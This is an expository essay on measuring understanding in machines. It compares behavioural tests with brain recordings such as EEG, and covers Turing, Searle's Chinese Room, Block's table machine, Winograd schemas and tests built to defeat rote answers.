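# Measuring understanding in machines: behavioural tests, brain signals such as EEG, and the problem of substrate

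## What understanding is and what a test of it must show

To understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another well enough to explain it and handle unfamiliar cases. Teachers and psychologists have always had to judge whether other people understand, and engineers now have to judge whether language models do. These models are neural networks that learn to predict text, often with further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. One source of evidence is a behavioural test, which looks only at what a person or system says or does. The other is a brain recording, which tracks brain activity while a person works on a task. Researchers developed this method on human brains, so it may not tell us anything about a computer.

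If someone praises a colleague only for being punctual, most readers infer that the speaker thinks little of the colleague. Language models can draw the same inference, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but researchers remain deeply divided over whether a model that does so understands the remark. If a person and a model both give the right answer, what more would we need to know before saying that both understand?

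Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, gives a human version of the puzzle. Two people do equally well on the bar exam and pass, one by memorising the answers and the other by studying law. Most people will agree that only the second knows any law, but they may have different reasons. They may think the memoriser lacks understanding because he will be unable to help his first client, or because of what is and isn't in his head on the day of the exam.

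### Two accounts and two falling-object machines

Those two reasons correspond to the two main accounts of understanding that Chen, Grimm and colleagues set out in *Machine understanding* (2026). On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able to do things such as predict it, solve problems about it, and say what would have happened if conditions had been different. On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal representation or process, regardless of test scores.

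Their worked example concerns two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table. It holds a finite set of observations, one distance for one second, another for two seconds and so on, and returns the entry for the time that someone types in. EQUATION stores no observations. It computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For two seconds the formula gives 19.6 metres, for three seconds 44.1. It ignores air friction, so on the times that the table covers, EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP. On one and the same assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%.

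Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all the test results but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark holds that understanding consists, at least in part, in performance on the assessment, and ranks LOOK-UP first. Dr Decode holds that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and ranks EQUATION first because of its internal structure. The formula states how distance depends on time (an object falls four times as far in twice the time), whereas in the table that dependence is at best implicit.

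A defender of an ability-based account can also prefer EQUATION, as Chen and colleagues point out, because it copes with more cases than LOOK-UP. If both systems are asked about 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing useful. If EQUATION kept its 76% on new times and LOOK-UP failed on all of them, replacing about one test question in twelve, picked at random, with a question about a time outside the table would make their scores equal. Replacing more would put EQUATION ahead. The two accounts still differ in their reasons for preferring EQUATION, and the difference matters when two systems agree on every question anyone has asked them. A model-based account can still distinguish the systems by their internal workings, while an ability-based account has to rely on questions nobody has asked yet.

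It matters whether a score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. If it is evidence, a high score supports a claim of understanding only to the extent that we can rule out other explanations, such as memorised answers. Researchers who use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) mostly treat scores as evidence, however they define understanding, because they want to know whether a system can reason in general and few care about the particular questions. Even if understanding is defined as an ability, a single score usually measures only a sample of performance, from which researchers infer the broader ability.

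Both accounts have problems. Performance can mislead, because developers tune systems to well-known benchmarks and the systems then do worse when the questions change slightly. A defender of the model-based account must say which internal properties count and how to detect them. Another problem for this account is that a system may have a model without using it well. If a person's brain encoded something corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation but she commonly misapplied the law, many people would hesitate to say that she understands it.

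In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands some property of a target when it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the target, connects to it in a stable way and supports reliable prediction. A pure memoriser scores zero on this account because it has compressed nothing, and most real systems fall somewhere between that and full understanding. *Beyond World Models* (2025) presents case studies meant to show that a system could track the states of its domain, and the transitions between them, and still fall short of human-level understanding. This is an objection to ending the inquiry once such a model is found, but it doesn't refute the model-based account, since its defenders can require a richer model.

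### The right history, and the right experience

Some philosophers think understanding requires more than abilities or internal models. One candidate for the extra requirement is the right history. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that assigns a picture to "class 949". That label is connected to strawberries only because the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries.

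In a stranger case, an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, from many conversations. A second patient, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but the system has never talked with her. Anyone who feels that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history alone. The system's present state and abilities are the same whichever patient one asks about, so no test or inspection of its workings could reveal the difference without records of its past conversations.

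The other candidate is conscious experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that her daughter hasn't felt it, not that she doesn't know the word. It is less clear that the experience is part of the understanding. Perhaps people have to feel love to build an adequate model of it, in which case the feeling causes the understanding, but the understanding consists of the model. People's sense that they understand something is also a poor guide to whether they do.

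Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, think that consciousness lies behind the whole quarrel over language models. They imagine a chatbot, Z, that runs on ordinary hardware, with its code and training data open to everyone. Z excels on every language test that anyone has devised or ever will, seemingly without any subjective experience. Does Z understand? They offer two definitions, one for each answer:

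- Functional understanding: a system functionally understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert.
- Conscious understanding: a system consciously understands a task if it functionally understands it and is also conscious, so that there is something it is like to be that system.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes functional understanding from human-like, experiential understanding, and denies that current models have the experiential kind.

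The definitions call for different measurements. Behavioural tests can show whether a system understands in the functional sense, without any evidence from the brain, and on this definition chess engines already understand chess. Goldstein and Stanovsky cite the philosopher Michael Dummett, who would credit a Martian or a robot with implicit knowledge of a language if it behaved as speakers do, even if its "internal mechanisms were entirely different". For conscious understanding, they recommend searching for neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies experience. But scientists look for those correlates in living organisms, and applying them to Z takes a theory of what consciousness requires. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that theories differ on those requirements, so the verdict on a given machine depends on which theory one starts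 from.

Goldstein and Stanovsky do not define the model-based account separately. They do consider the objection that everything depends on how Z works inside, since Z might be a gigantic look-up table. They reply that a finite table must fail on some of a language's infinitely many sentences, so Z could not be a table. This seems right about Z, but nobody will ever have Z to examine. Real systems pass finite tests, which can leave open whether a system has a model of its subject or many stored answers.

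### What an EEG records

Brain researchers have proposed their own version of the model-based account. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the brain's language regions achieve only shallow understanding. These regions respond about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. They hypothesize that deep understanding requires the language regions to pass information to other regions, which build mental models of minds, objects and places.

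If the hypothesis is correct, activity in those other regions during reading could serve as a neural signature, meaning a measurable pattern of brain activity that researchers take as a sign of understanding or of a step in it. Casto and colleagues rely mainly on functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen and is good at showing where activity occurs. To study when it occurs, researchers often use electroencephalography (EEG).

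An EEG records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp and a reference electrode. The electrodes are large and far from the cells, so they register only the summed activity of many neurons, tens of thousands by the estimate in *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* explains why the signal comes mostly from neurons receiving signals rather than firing. When a neuron receives a signal from another, the voltage across its membrane shifts by only 0.1 to 10 millivolts, but the shift lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough to overlap with the shifts in neighbouring cells. The spike that a firing neuron produces is larger, 70 to 110 millivolts, but lasts only about 0.3 milliseconds, so the spikes of neighbouring cells seldom coincide closely enough to add up.

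The cells must also be aligned. Pyramidal cells, a type of neuron in the cortex, stand parallel to one another and at right angles to the cortex's surface, so their electrical fields reinforce each other. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* reports that the resulting signal can be used to time events to the millisecond but to locate them only to within 10 to 20 millimetres.

An EEG produces only a set of curves of voltage against time. To find a signature of anything in those curves, researchers have to compare them with something they already know. For instance, the N400 is a negative deflection about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is larger when the word fits its context badly. Researchers could discover this because they had chosen the words and knew which ones fitted.

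Pyramidal cells are part of the brain's substrate, the physical material in which its processes run. Substrate independence is the claim that a mental capacity depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) defines a related claim, multiple realizability, as the claim that the same mental state can occur in systems with different physical, computational or architectural properties. Arithmetic is substrate independent, since EQUATION would give the same distances whether computed by a silicon chip, brass gears or a clerk with a pencil. Philosophers dispute whether understanding resembles arithmetic in this respect. If it does, substrate independence would apply to the capacity to understand, but it would give no reason to expect an N400 from a machine, because that voltage depends on rows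 of parallel cells.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the need for known cases

An exam or a brain recording can miss understanding that is there, or indicate understanding that isn't. Medical statisticians measure how well a test avoids these errors by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the proportion of cases with a condition that the test correctly identifies as positive, and specificity is the proportion of cases without it that the test correctly identifies as negative. *Diagnostic tests 1* (Altman and Bland, 1994) illustrates both with a liver scan. Of 258 patients with abnormal livers, the scan correctly identified 231 and missed 27, a sensitivity of 90%. Of 86 patients with normal livers, it correctly identified 54 and wrongly classed 32 as abnormal, a specificity of 63%.

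Both figures are necessary, since a test that always came out positive would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity. Calculating either one requires knowing the true state of each liver independently of the scan. Biopsy, surgery or post-mortem examination established this, giving the totals of 258 and 86.

Specificity can also change from one population to another. Bayne and colleagues point out that following commands may be a highly specific sign of consciousness in human patients but a poor one in certain AI systems. The same is plausibly true of the bar exam. Few human candidates could memorise enough answers to pass without learning some law, so false alarms are rare. A machine with a vast store of text does not have this limit, so an examiner would be guessing if they assumed that the exam was as specific for machines as it is for law students.

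Estimating a test's error rates requires systems whose understanding, or lack of it, is already settled, and what settles it depends on the account of understanding. LOOK-UP and EQUATION are useful because their builders know exactly what is inside them. Even so, if a test passes LOOK-UP because of its 83%, Dr Decode would count a false alarm and Dr Benchmark a correct detection. Error rates are even harder to estimate for tests of conscious understanding. There is no machine that everyone agrees is conscious, so we can't calculate a test's sensitivity, the share of conscious machines it detects. People might agree that pocket calculators are not conscious, but calculators are so unlike language models that a test's negative results on them are little evidence of how often it would raise a false alarm on a language model.

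## Can behaviour alone show understanding?

A behavioural test lets an examiner put off deciding what a machine must have inside it to count as understanding anything. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to drop that question altogether. He thought "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most later writers use, the judge just has to tell a machine from a person.

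Turing chose typed conversation because it hides voices and faces but still allows questions on almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and adds 34,957 to 70,764. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100, as a person might. Turing expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose, so doing well in the game depends on resembling people as well as on ability. He accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose. Failing the test therefore proves little, and the dispute has mostly been about what passing it shows.

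In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that writing a sonnet would not be enough unless the machine wrote it "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He pointed out that we would also have to be another person to be sure that they think, but in practice we follow a polite convention that everyone does. He also described an oral examination in which a machine is asked why the first line of its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine answers that "spring" wouldn't scan, and that "winter" would, but nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy trick, like playing a recording of somebody reading a poem.

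The second reply, which appeals to the oral examination, is better. People do judge each other by behaviour, but they also know that other people have bodies and upbringings like their own, and they don't know this about a machine. The oral examination doesn't depend on this similarity. Each question follows up on the last answer, so a candidate who has only prepared answers should soon run out of them.

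### A horse that gave the right answers

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, set him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. He was often right even when strangers asked the questions and von Osten was absent, which seemed to rule out a trick.

When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer, or whom the horse couldn't see, Hans's accuracy collapsed. Pfungst found that people unknowingly leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count reached the right number. Hans started and stopped tapping in response to their posture, and the questioner did the arithmetic.

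Pfungst used a better behavioural test, without examining the horse's brain, to show that Clever Hans wasn't really doing arithmetic, though the case is often cited as a warning against trusting behaviour. He could design the test because he suspected that the answers came from the people in the room. Without that suspicion, more correct answers to ordinary sums would only have added to the horse's reputation.

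### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that a program could pass any test of conversation and still understand nothing. His example was software by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer by drawing on stored information about restaurants.

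Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room. The thought experiment runs as follows:

1. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing.
2. They hand him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch. The rules mention only the shapes of the symbols.
3. They hand him a third batch, with rules for choosing which symbols to send back.
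4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he returns answers. The rules are the program.
5. The rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those too. His answers look equally good from outside in both languages, but he understands only the English stories. He has everything the computer has (the inputs, the outputs and the program), so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The program has syntax (rules for handling shapes) but no semantics (meaning). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target is functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of its causal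 role, meaning what causes it and what it does.

In the "systems reply", some of Searle's critics argue that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

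This answer rests on the doubtful assumption that if the man doesn't understand, nothing he carries out can amount to understanding. Someone could memorise a chess program without learning that it had anything to do with chess, and win games by carrying out its steps. He wouldn't know that he was playing, but the procedure would still choose good moves. A defender of the systems reply can say something similar about Chinese. Searle considers the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language, and objects that the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which, but whether it knows more than that is the point in dispute. He also complains, fairly, that his critics' only reason to believe that a subsystem understands Chinese is that it passes the test. The thought experiment seems unable to settle the matter for anyone who doesn't already share one side's intuition.

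The "robot reply" is that the computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to match and still doesn't know what any of them mean. He also points out that adding causal connections to the world means giving up the claim that handling symbols is enough for understanding.

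Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* maintains that language models have refuted the argument. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers that gives its position in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. In a simplified version with one axis for deadliness and another for speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). This is a kind of semantics, and models that also process images can connect the word "apple" with pictures of apples.

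Searle has answers to both points. The man in the room could do the arithmetic on these lists by hand and never learn which list stood for apples, and adding a camera repeats the robot reply, which Searle has already answered. If his argument worked in 1980, it still works. But language models do make a difference on a model-based account of understanding, because the rulebook now contains a structure that reflects how things in the world are related, and that may matter more than what the man knows.

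Searle accepts behaviour as evidence of mental states more readily than his reputation suggests. If a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, he says, it would be rational to attribute mental states to it as long as we knew nothing more about it. If we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, we should stop attributing them. When critics ask how he knows that other people understand, he replies that he is asking what we attribute to people, not how we know they have it. Since we know from the start that a language model runs on a computer, his view implies that nothing it did could ever count as evidence that it understands.

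### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block also argues that what happens inside a system matters, but his argument doesn't depend on what a man in a room would feel. He begins by repairing Turing's test, because human judges are too easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it found "father" and asked what else came to mind about the person's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considers defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks nobody makes, so that the definition doesn't depend on how gullible a judge is.

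Block then describes a machine that meets even this definition. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, explains how it works. The machine stores a tree of all possible conversations of up to, say, an hour. For every possible opening remark, the tree contains one sensible reply, perhaps the one a fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. For every remark that could follow that reply, it contains another, and so on. The machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It could pass any test lasting up to an hour, although the intelligence in its replies is Aunt Bertha's and Block says that the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster".

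The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a thing. Suppose that the interrogator has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and that every remark is 20 words long. With 10,000 choices for each of 20 positions, the number of possible remarks is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

and the table needs an entry for each of them just to answer the first remark. It needs 10¹⁶⁰ entries for the second, because any remark can follow any other. Most of these strings of words are gibberish, but a person would have some reply to gibberish, so the machine needs one too. Shieber estimates that the whole universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. A table for one remark would fit into that, at least in principle, and a table for two would not.

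Even with the gibberish left out, the storage needed soon exceeds the capacity of the universe. Shieber estimates that ordinary English carries about five bits of information per word, which makes roughly 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, likely remarks of 20 words. He also raises his estimate of the universe's capacity to a very generous 10²⁰⁰ bits, but about 140 words of conversation, less than a minute at normal speaking speed, would need more than that. A later summary of his work, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), also accounts for how fast information can travel, and cuts the limit to a few seconds.

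A machine might still get lucky with the questions it is asked, and Shieber uses statistics to show how unlikely this is. Suppose a machine would respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a tester draws 1,000 sequences at random, the chance that the machine responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them is about 1 in 10²⁷. Such a score is therefore very strong evidence of a general capacity, which a machine with limited storage can't have got by memorising.

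Pruss (2024) grants that we obviously couldn't build a machine like Block's, but argues that a behavioural definition of intelligence is wrong if even one possible machine could meet it without being intelligent. Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, reply that empirical science deals with what is physically possible, and that a machine searching a table of that size would take far too long to hold a conversation. Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. Block's machine is a good reason not to define understanding as a capacity for sensible conversation, but it gives us no reason to suspect that a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour is reading from a complete table.

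A real machine may well combine looking up answers with working them out. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires the table in Block's argument to be exhaustive and not "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That rule is sensible for the thought experiment, but an examiner of real systems has to worry about tricks, and the calculations about storage don't exclude them. Suppose that LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, had an extra rule that returned the average of two neighbouring distances for any time between their entries. If its entries matched the formula, it would give about 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, close to EQUATION's 30.6, although nothing inside it would specify how distance depends on time. A much larger system could combine many stored answers with many such rules.

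Shieber's statistics offer limited protection here, because they assume that the tester draws questions at random from all possible ones. Human examiners tend to ask what people usually ask, and stored answers and shortcuts work best on those questions. Shieber proposes that an agent is intelligent if it can converse sensibly about anything without exponentially growing storage. A compact system must generalise somehow, but it may do so either by grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another or by relying on regularities in how people ask about it.

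### Inferring hidden processes from behaviour

A teacher judges whether a pupil understands fractions from the pupil's behaviour, without examining any neurons. Palminteri and Wu think machine minds should be studied the same way. Their subject is consciousness, and they argue against a principle they call computational equivalence. Researchers who apply this principle look in the machine for a computation that some theory connects with consciousness, and if they can't find it, they conclude that the machine is probably not conscious.

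Palminteri and Wu accept that finding the right computation could be enough to show consciousness, but they deny that it is necessary. To make it a requirement, researchers would have to agree on which computation matters and be able to check whether a machine performs it. They don't agree, and a language model with billions of parameters is about as hard to interpret as a brain. Psychologists developed the theories by observing what people did in experiments and inferring a hidden process that would explain it. Researchers also generally identify neural signatures by their correlation with behaviour. Someone who demands proof that a machine performs the right computation is therefore asking for evidence that nobody can supply for human beings.

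Their alternative is the behavioural inference principle: attribute a hidden process to a system when doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They express it with Bayes' rule,

P(C|B) = P(B|C) × P(C) / P(B)

where C is the hidden process and B the behaviour. P(C) is the probability that the system has the process, judged before anyone sees the behaviour. P(B|C) is the probability of the behaviour if the process is present, and P(B) is its probability whether or not the process is present. The result, P(C|B), is the probability of the process given the behaviour. For consciousness, Palminteri and Wu set P(C) at effectively 1 for other people and much lower for machines, which are physically unlike us and include no known conscious example. The same conversation can therefore justify different conclusions about a person and a machine. They themselves think that today's language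 models are very likely not conscious.

Most of this argument also applies to understanding, and in some ways it works better there. Testers know to look for good explanations and success with new cases. They also don't have to start out certain that a person understands a given subject, such as Chinese or contract law, and they can check an exam result against what the candidate does later. If understanding requires consciousness, however, testers again face every difficulty of detecting consciousness.

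The comparison with brains is limited because engineers can record and change every number in a language model while it runs, and nobody can do that with a living brain. Dr Decode, the imaginary scientist who ranks systems by their internal structure, can accept behaviour as evidence and still want to look inside. It is unreasonable to demand proof of the right computation before crediting a machine with any understanding, but it seems reasonable to use internal evidence where it exists. Palminteri and Wu allow for such evidence, and expect direct comparisons of computations to become easier as researchers learn to interpret the models.

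Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) argue in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* that rule-following is enough to explain everything intelligent machines do, so there is no need to attribute understanding to them. But a complete account of a person's neurons might not mention understanding either, and few people would conclude that she understood nothing. We say that she understands fractions because this lets us predict which new problems she will probably solve, which would be very hard to work out from her neurons. If attributing understanding to a machine lets us predict its successes and failures equally well, the fact that it follows rules is a poor reason not to do so.

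### Signs of understanding without the usual cause

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and much of that text shows signs of understanding because its writers understood something. A system that learns to produce similar text might reproduce those signs without the understanding that caused them in the writers. Palminteri and Wu call this mimicry and connect it with the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

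Training on human writing could greatly weaken the evidence that a good answer provides of understanding, as an example with invented numbers shows. An examiner thinks there is a 1% chance that a machine understands contract law, and expects a system that did understand it to explain a clause well 90% of the time. If a system without understanding would explain the clause well only once in a thousand attempts, then by Bayes' rule one good explanation raises the 1% to about 90%. If training on legal documents lets a system without understanding succeed half the time, the same explanation raises the 1% to only about 1.8%. More questions of the same kind may not help much, since a system trained on the textbooks could answer them all well without understanding.

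This objection weakens the evidence that language models understand, but it doesn't show that they lack understanding. Law students also learn from text and pick up their teachers' phrases, and some of them come to understand the law. The objection also affects some evidence more than others. A model writing "I see what you mean" is almost no evidence of understanding, because people write that constantly. A correct solution to a problem unlike anything in the training text is much stronger evidence, because the model had nothing similar to copy. Palminteri and Wu therefore recommend tests of problem-solving across varied domains and exchanges that depend closely on context. However, it is hard to know what counts as unlike the training text, especially for an examiner who can't search it.

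### Harnad's ladder

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that text is too narrow a basis for a test, however new the questions are. He distinguishes several levels of Turing test:

| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| T2 | Everything a person can do in written conversation |
| T3 | Everything a person can do with words and with a body in the world |
| T4 | All of that, and the internal workings of a human brain too |

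T2 is roughly Turing's test. Harnad's *Propositionality* explains why he wants T3. Children first learn to recognise things by seeing and handling them, and then learn their names. Once they have enough names, they can learn others from descriptions. A child who knows horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without seeing one. Harnad calls this connection between words and things grounding, and he thinks that a language model has the descriptions but lacks the grounded names they depend on. In his view, much of its output recombines what people have written.

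Harnad doesn't think adding a camera and a pair of hands to a language model is enough. He dismisses a demonstration of a talking robot with some visual recognition and manual skills as a toy, because the robot could act on very few of the things it could talk about. To pass T3, a robot would have to do and say anything a person could, for a lifetime, without other people being able to tell the difference. Harnad thinks such a robot would have grounded words and would probably be able to feel as well.

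T3 is much harder to pass by repeating other people's words. Someone who has only read about knots may describe a bowline perfectly and still fail to tie one. But T3 is still a behavioural test, and Searle's answer to the robot reply applies in full. He argues that he could sit inside the robot, match symbols all its life and understand none of them. T3 may also be too strict. A paralysed mathematician can understand a proof without being able to hold a pencil, so a machine's lack of hands doesn't show that it fails to understand mathematics.

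T4 requires a machine to resemble us internally as well as in its behaviour. Block agrees that internal processing matters, since he denies that a machine answering from a stored table is intelligent, but he doesn't think the processing has to resemble ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work by quite different mechanisms. Denying that they are intelligent would, he says, be "crude human chauvinism". A silicon computer fails T4 automatically if the likeness has to include living neurons. If the likeness only has to cover how the brain organises its processing, a computer might pass, but researchers would first have to find out which features of that organisation matter for understanding. To do that, they have to compare people's brain activity with what those people can show that they understand.

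## Behavioural tests in complex and unfamiliar situations, and how AI systems did

A behavioural test of understanding needs questions that can't be answered correctly from memory or by shortcuts. One famous attempt used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Almost everyone takes "it" to mean the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader seems to need common sense about what fits inside what.

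In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs as an alternative to Turing's. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd. In Winograd's example from the 1970s, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Levesque wanted puzzles that people could solve at once but that no program could solve by counting which words usually occur together.

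By 2019 several language models got more than 90% of Winograd schemas right, as Kocijan and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The models had been trained on a large amount of ordinary text and then on similar pronoun puzzles. Few researchers concluded that the models had common sense. Some of the puzzles could be solved from word associations alone. If a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, a program can pick the roof because people often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees. The puzzles had also been on the web for years, so they might have been in the training data.

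Marking the sentences in pairs gives no credit to a program that ignores the word that differs between them. Such a program gives the same answer to both sentences, so it gets one right. It scores 50% if the examiner counts sentences separately, but 0% if the examiner counts only pairs with two right answers.

A benchmark of short arguments had a similar history. One item claims that Google isn't a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The solver must pick the assumption this argument needs, either that other search engines don't redirect to Google or that they all do. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on this benchmark. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes the result as a clear case of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on accidental regularities in the data that people usually don't notice.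 Niven and Kao found in 2019 that one such regularity was the word "not", which appeared more often in the right assumptions than in the wrong ones. When they added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, so that "Google is a harmful monopoly" needed the other assumption, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance.

### Six ways to make rote learning fail

Changing a question's wording is one of several ways examiners guard against memorised answers. The table shows six of them using questions about falling objects, all of which ignore air friction.

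| Device | Example item | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Altered wording | A spanner slips from a window cleaner's hand. How far below her is it two seconds later? | 19.6 metres |
| New situation | How far would it fall in two seconds on the Moon, where g is about 1.6? | 3.2 metres |
| "What if" question | What if the spanner were twice as heavy? | It would fall just as far |
| Using a concept after defining it | Define free fall. Is a ball that someone has thrown upwards in free fall while it is still rising? | Yes, because gravity is the only force on it |
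| Explaining | Why does an object fall four times as far in twice the time? | It falls for twice as long, at twice the average speed |
| Acting without knowing the rules | A screen shows a ball, a cup and four unlabelled buttons, in a world where things fall sideways | The player has to find out by trying |

LOOK-UP, the imaginary table of falling distances, would answer the spanner question if someone typed in the time, but its answer would be wrong on the Moon. EQUATION would give the right distance there once someone changed its value for g, but it couldn't explain why the distance quadruples when the time doubles, or press a button. A system can have some of these abilities without the others, so an examiner who relies on just one kind of test may overrate or underrate it.

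A test situation also becomes less useful once many people have written about it. Many physics textbooks describe objects falling on the Moon, so a language model may have learned from many versions of a question that a pupil sees for the first time in the exam. Invented rules are safer because nobody has written about them.

### Tests designed to measure understanding

Most benchmarks measure performance in some subject and leave readers to decide what it implies about understanding. A few researchers have tried to test understanding itself. Bieger and Thórisson, in *Evaluating Understanding*, hold that a system understands something to the extent that its internal models capture how the thing's parts relate to each other and to the rest of the world. They propose four kinds of test as evidence of such models and illustrate them with logic circuits. An AND gate switches on when both inputs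 are on, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate when its input is off.

- Prediction: the system learns the state of some parts of a circuit and works out others, backwards as well as forwards. If an AND gate is on, both its inputs must be on.
- Goal achievement: the system has to switch on a particular output before a deadline without ever switching on another part of the circuit. It controls two of the inputs and can only watch the third.
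- Explanation: one input of an AND gate has been on all along and the other has just come on. If someone asks why the output came on, the system should name the input that changed.
- Re-creation: the system builds an OR gate out of one AND gate and three NOT gates.

The solution to the last task is to put a NOT gate on each input, feed the results into the AND gate and put the third NOT gate on the AND gate's output. The AND gate is then on only when both original inputs are off, so the final output is off only in that case, as with an OR gate.

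Bieger and Thórisson accept that a system without understanding might pass some of these tests, but think it unlikely to pass all four. That is plausible for a system that has to learn about circuits by experiment, but less convincing for a language model, because the trick with the NOT gates is standard in introductions to digital logic. Another question they suggest, how to play tennis in microgravity, is harder to prepare for. They also warn that a failed test can be misleading, since a system may have an accurate model of a circuit and still be unable to reason backwards from an output to its causes.

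Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, focus on explanation and borrow a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who grasps that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Krenn and colleagues would credit a machine with scientific understanding if it could recognise such consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or if it could pass on its understanding to a human expert.

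In their test, a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions each of them separately. The teacher passes if the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, across various contexts and on non-trivial questions.

A program that only predicts would fail this test, however accurate it was. Krenn and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but doesn't explain them. Success in teaching would be weak evidence on its own, because textbooks also transfer understanding to students without having any. The referee's questions to the teacher address this problem, since a book can't answer them. A more serious difficulty is that language models have more practice in producing explanations than anything else. It would help if the referee also gave both participants problems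 to solve.

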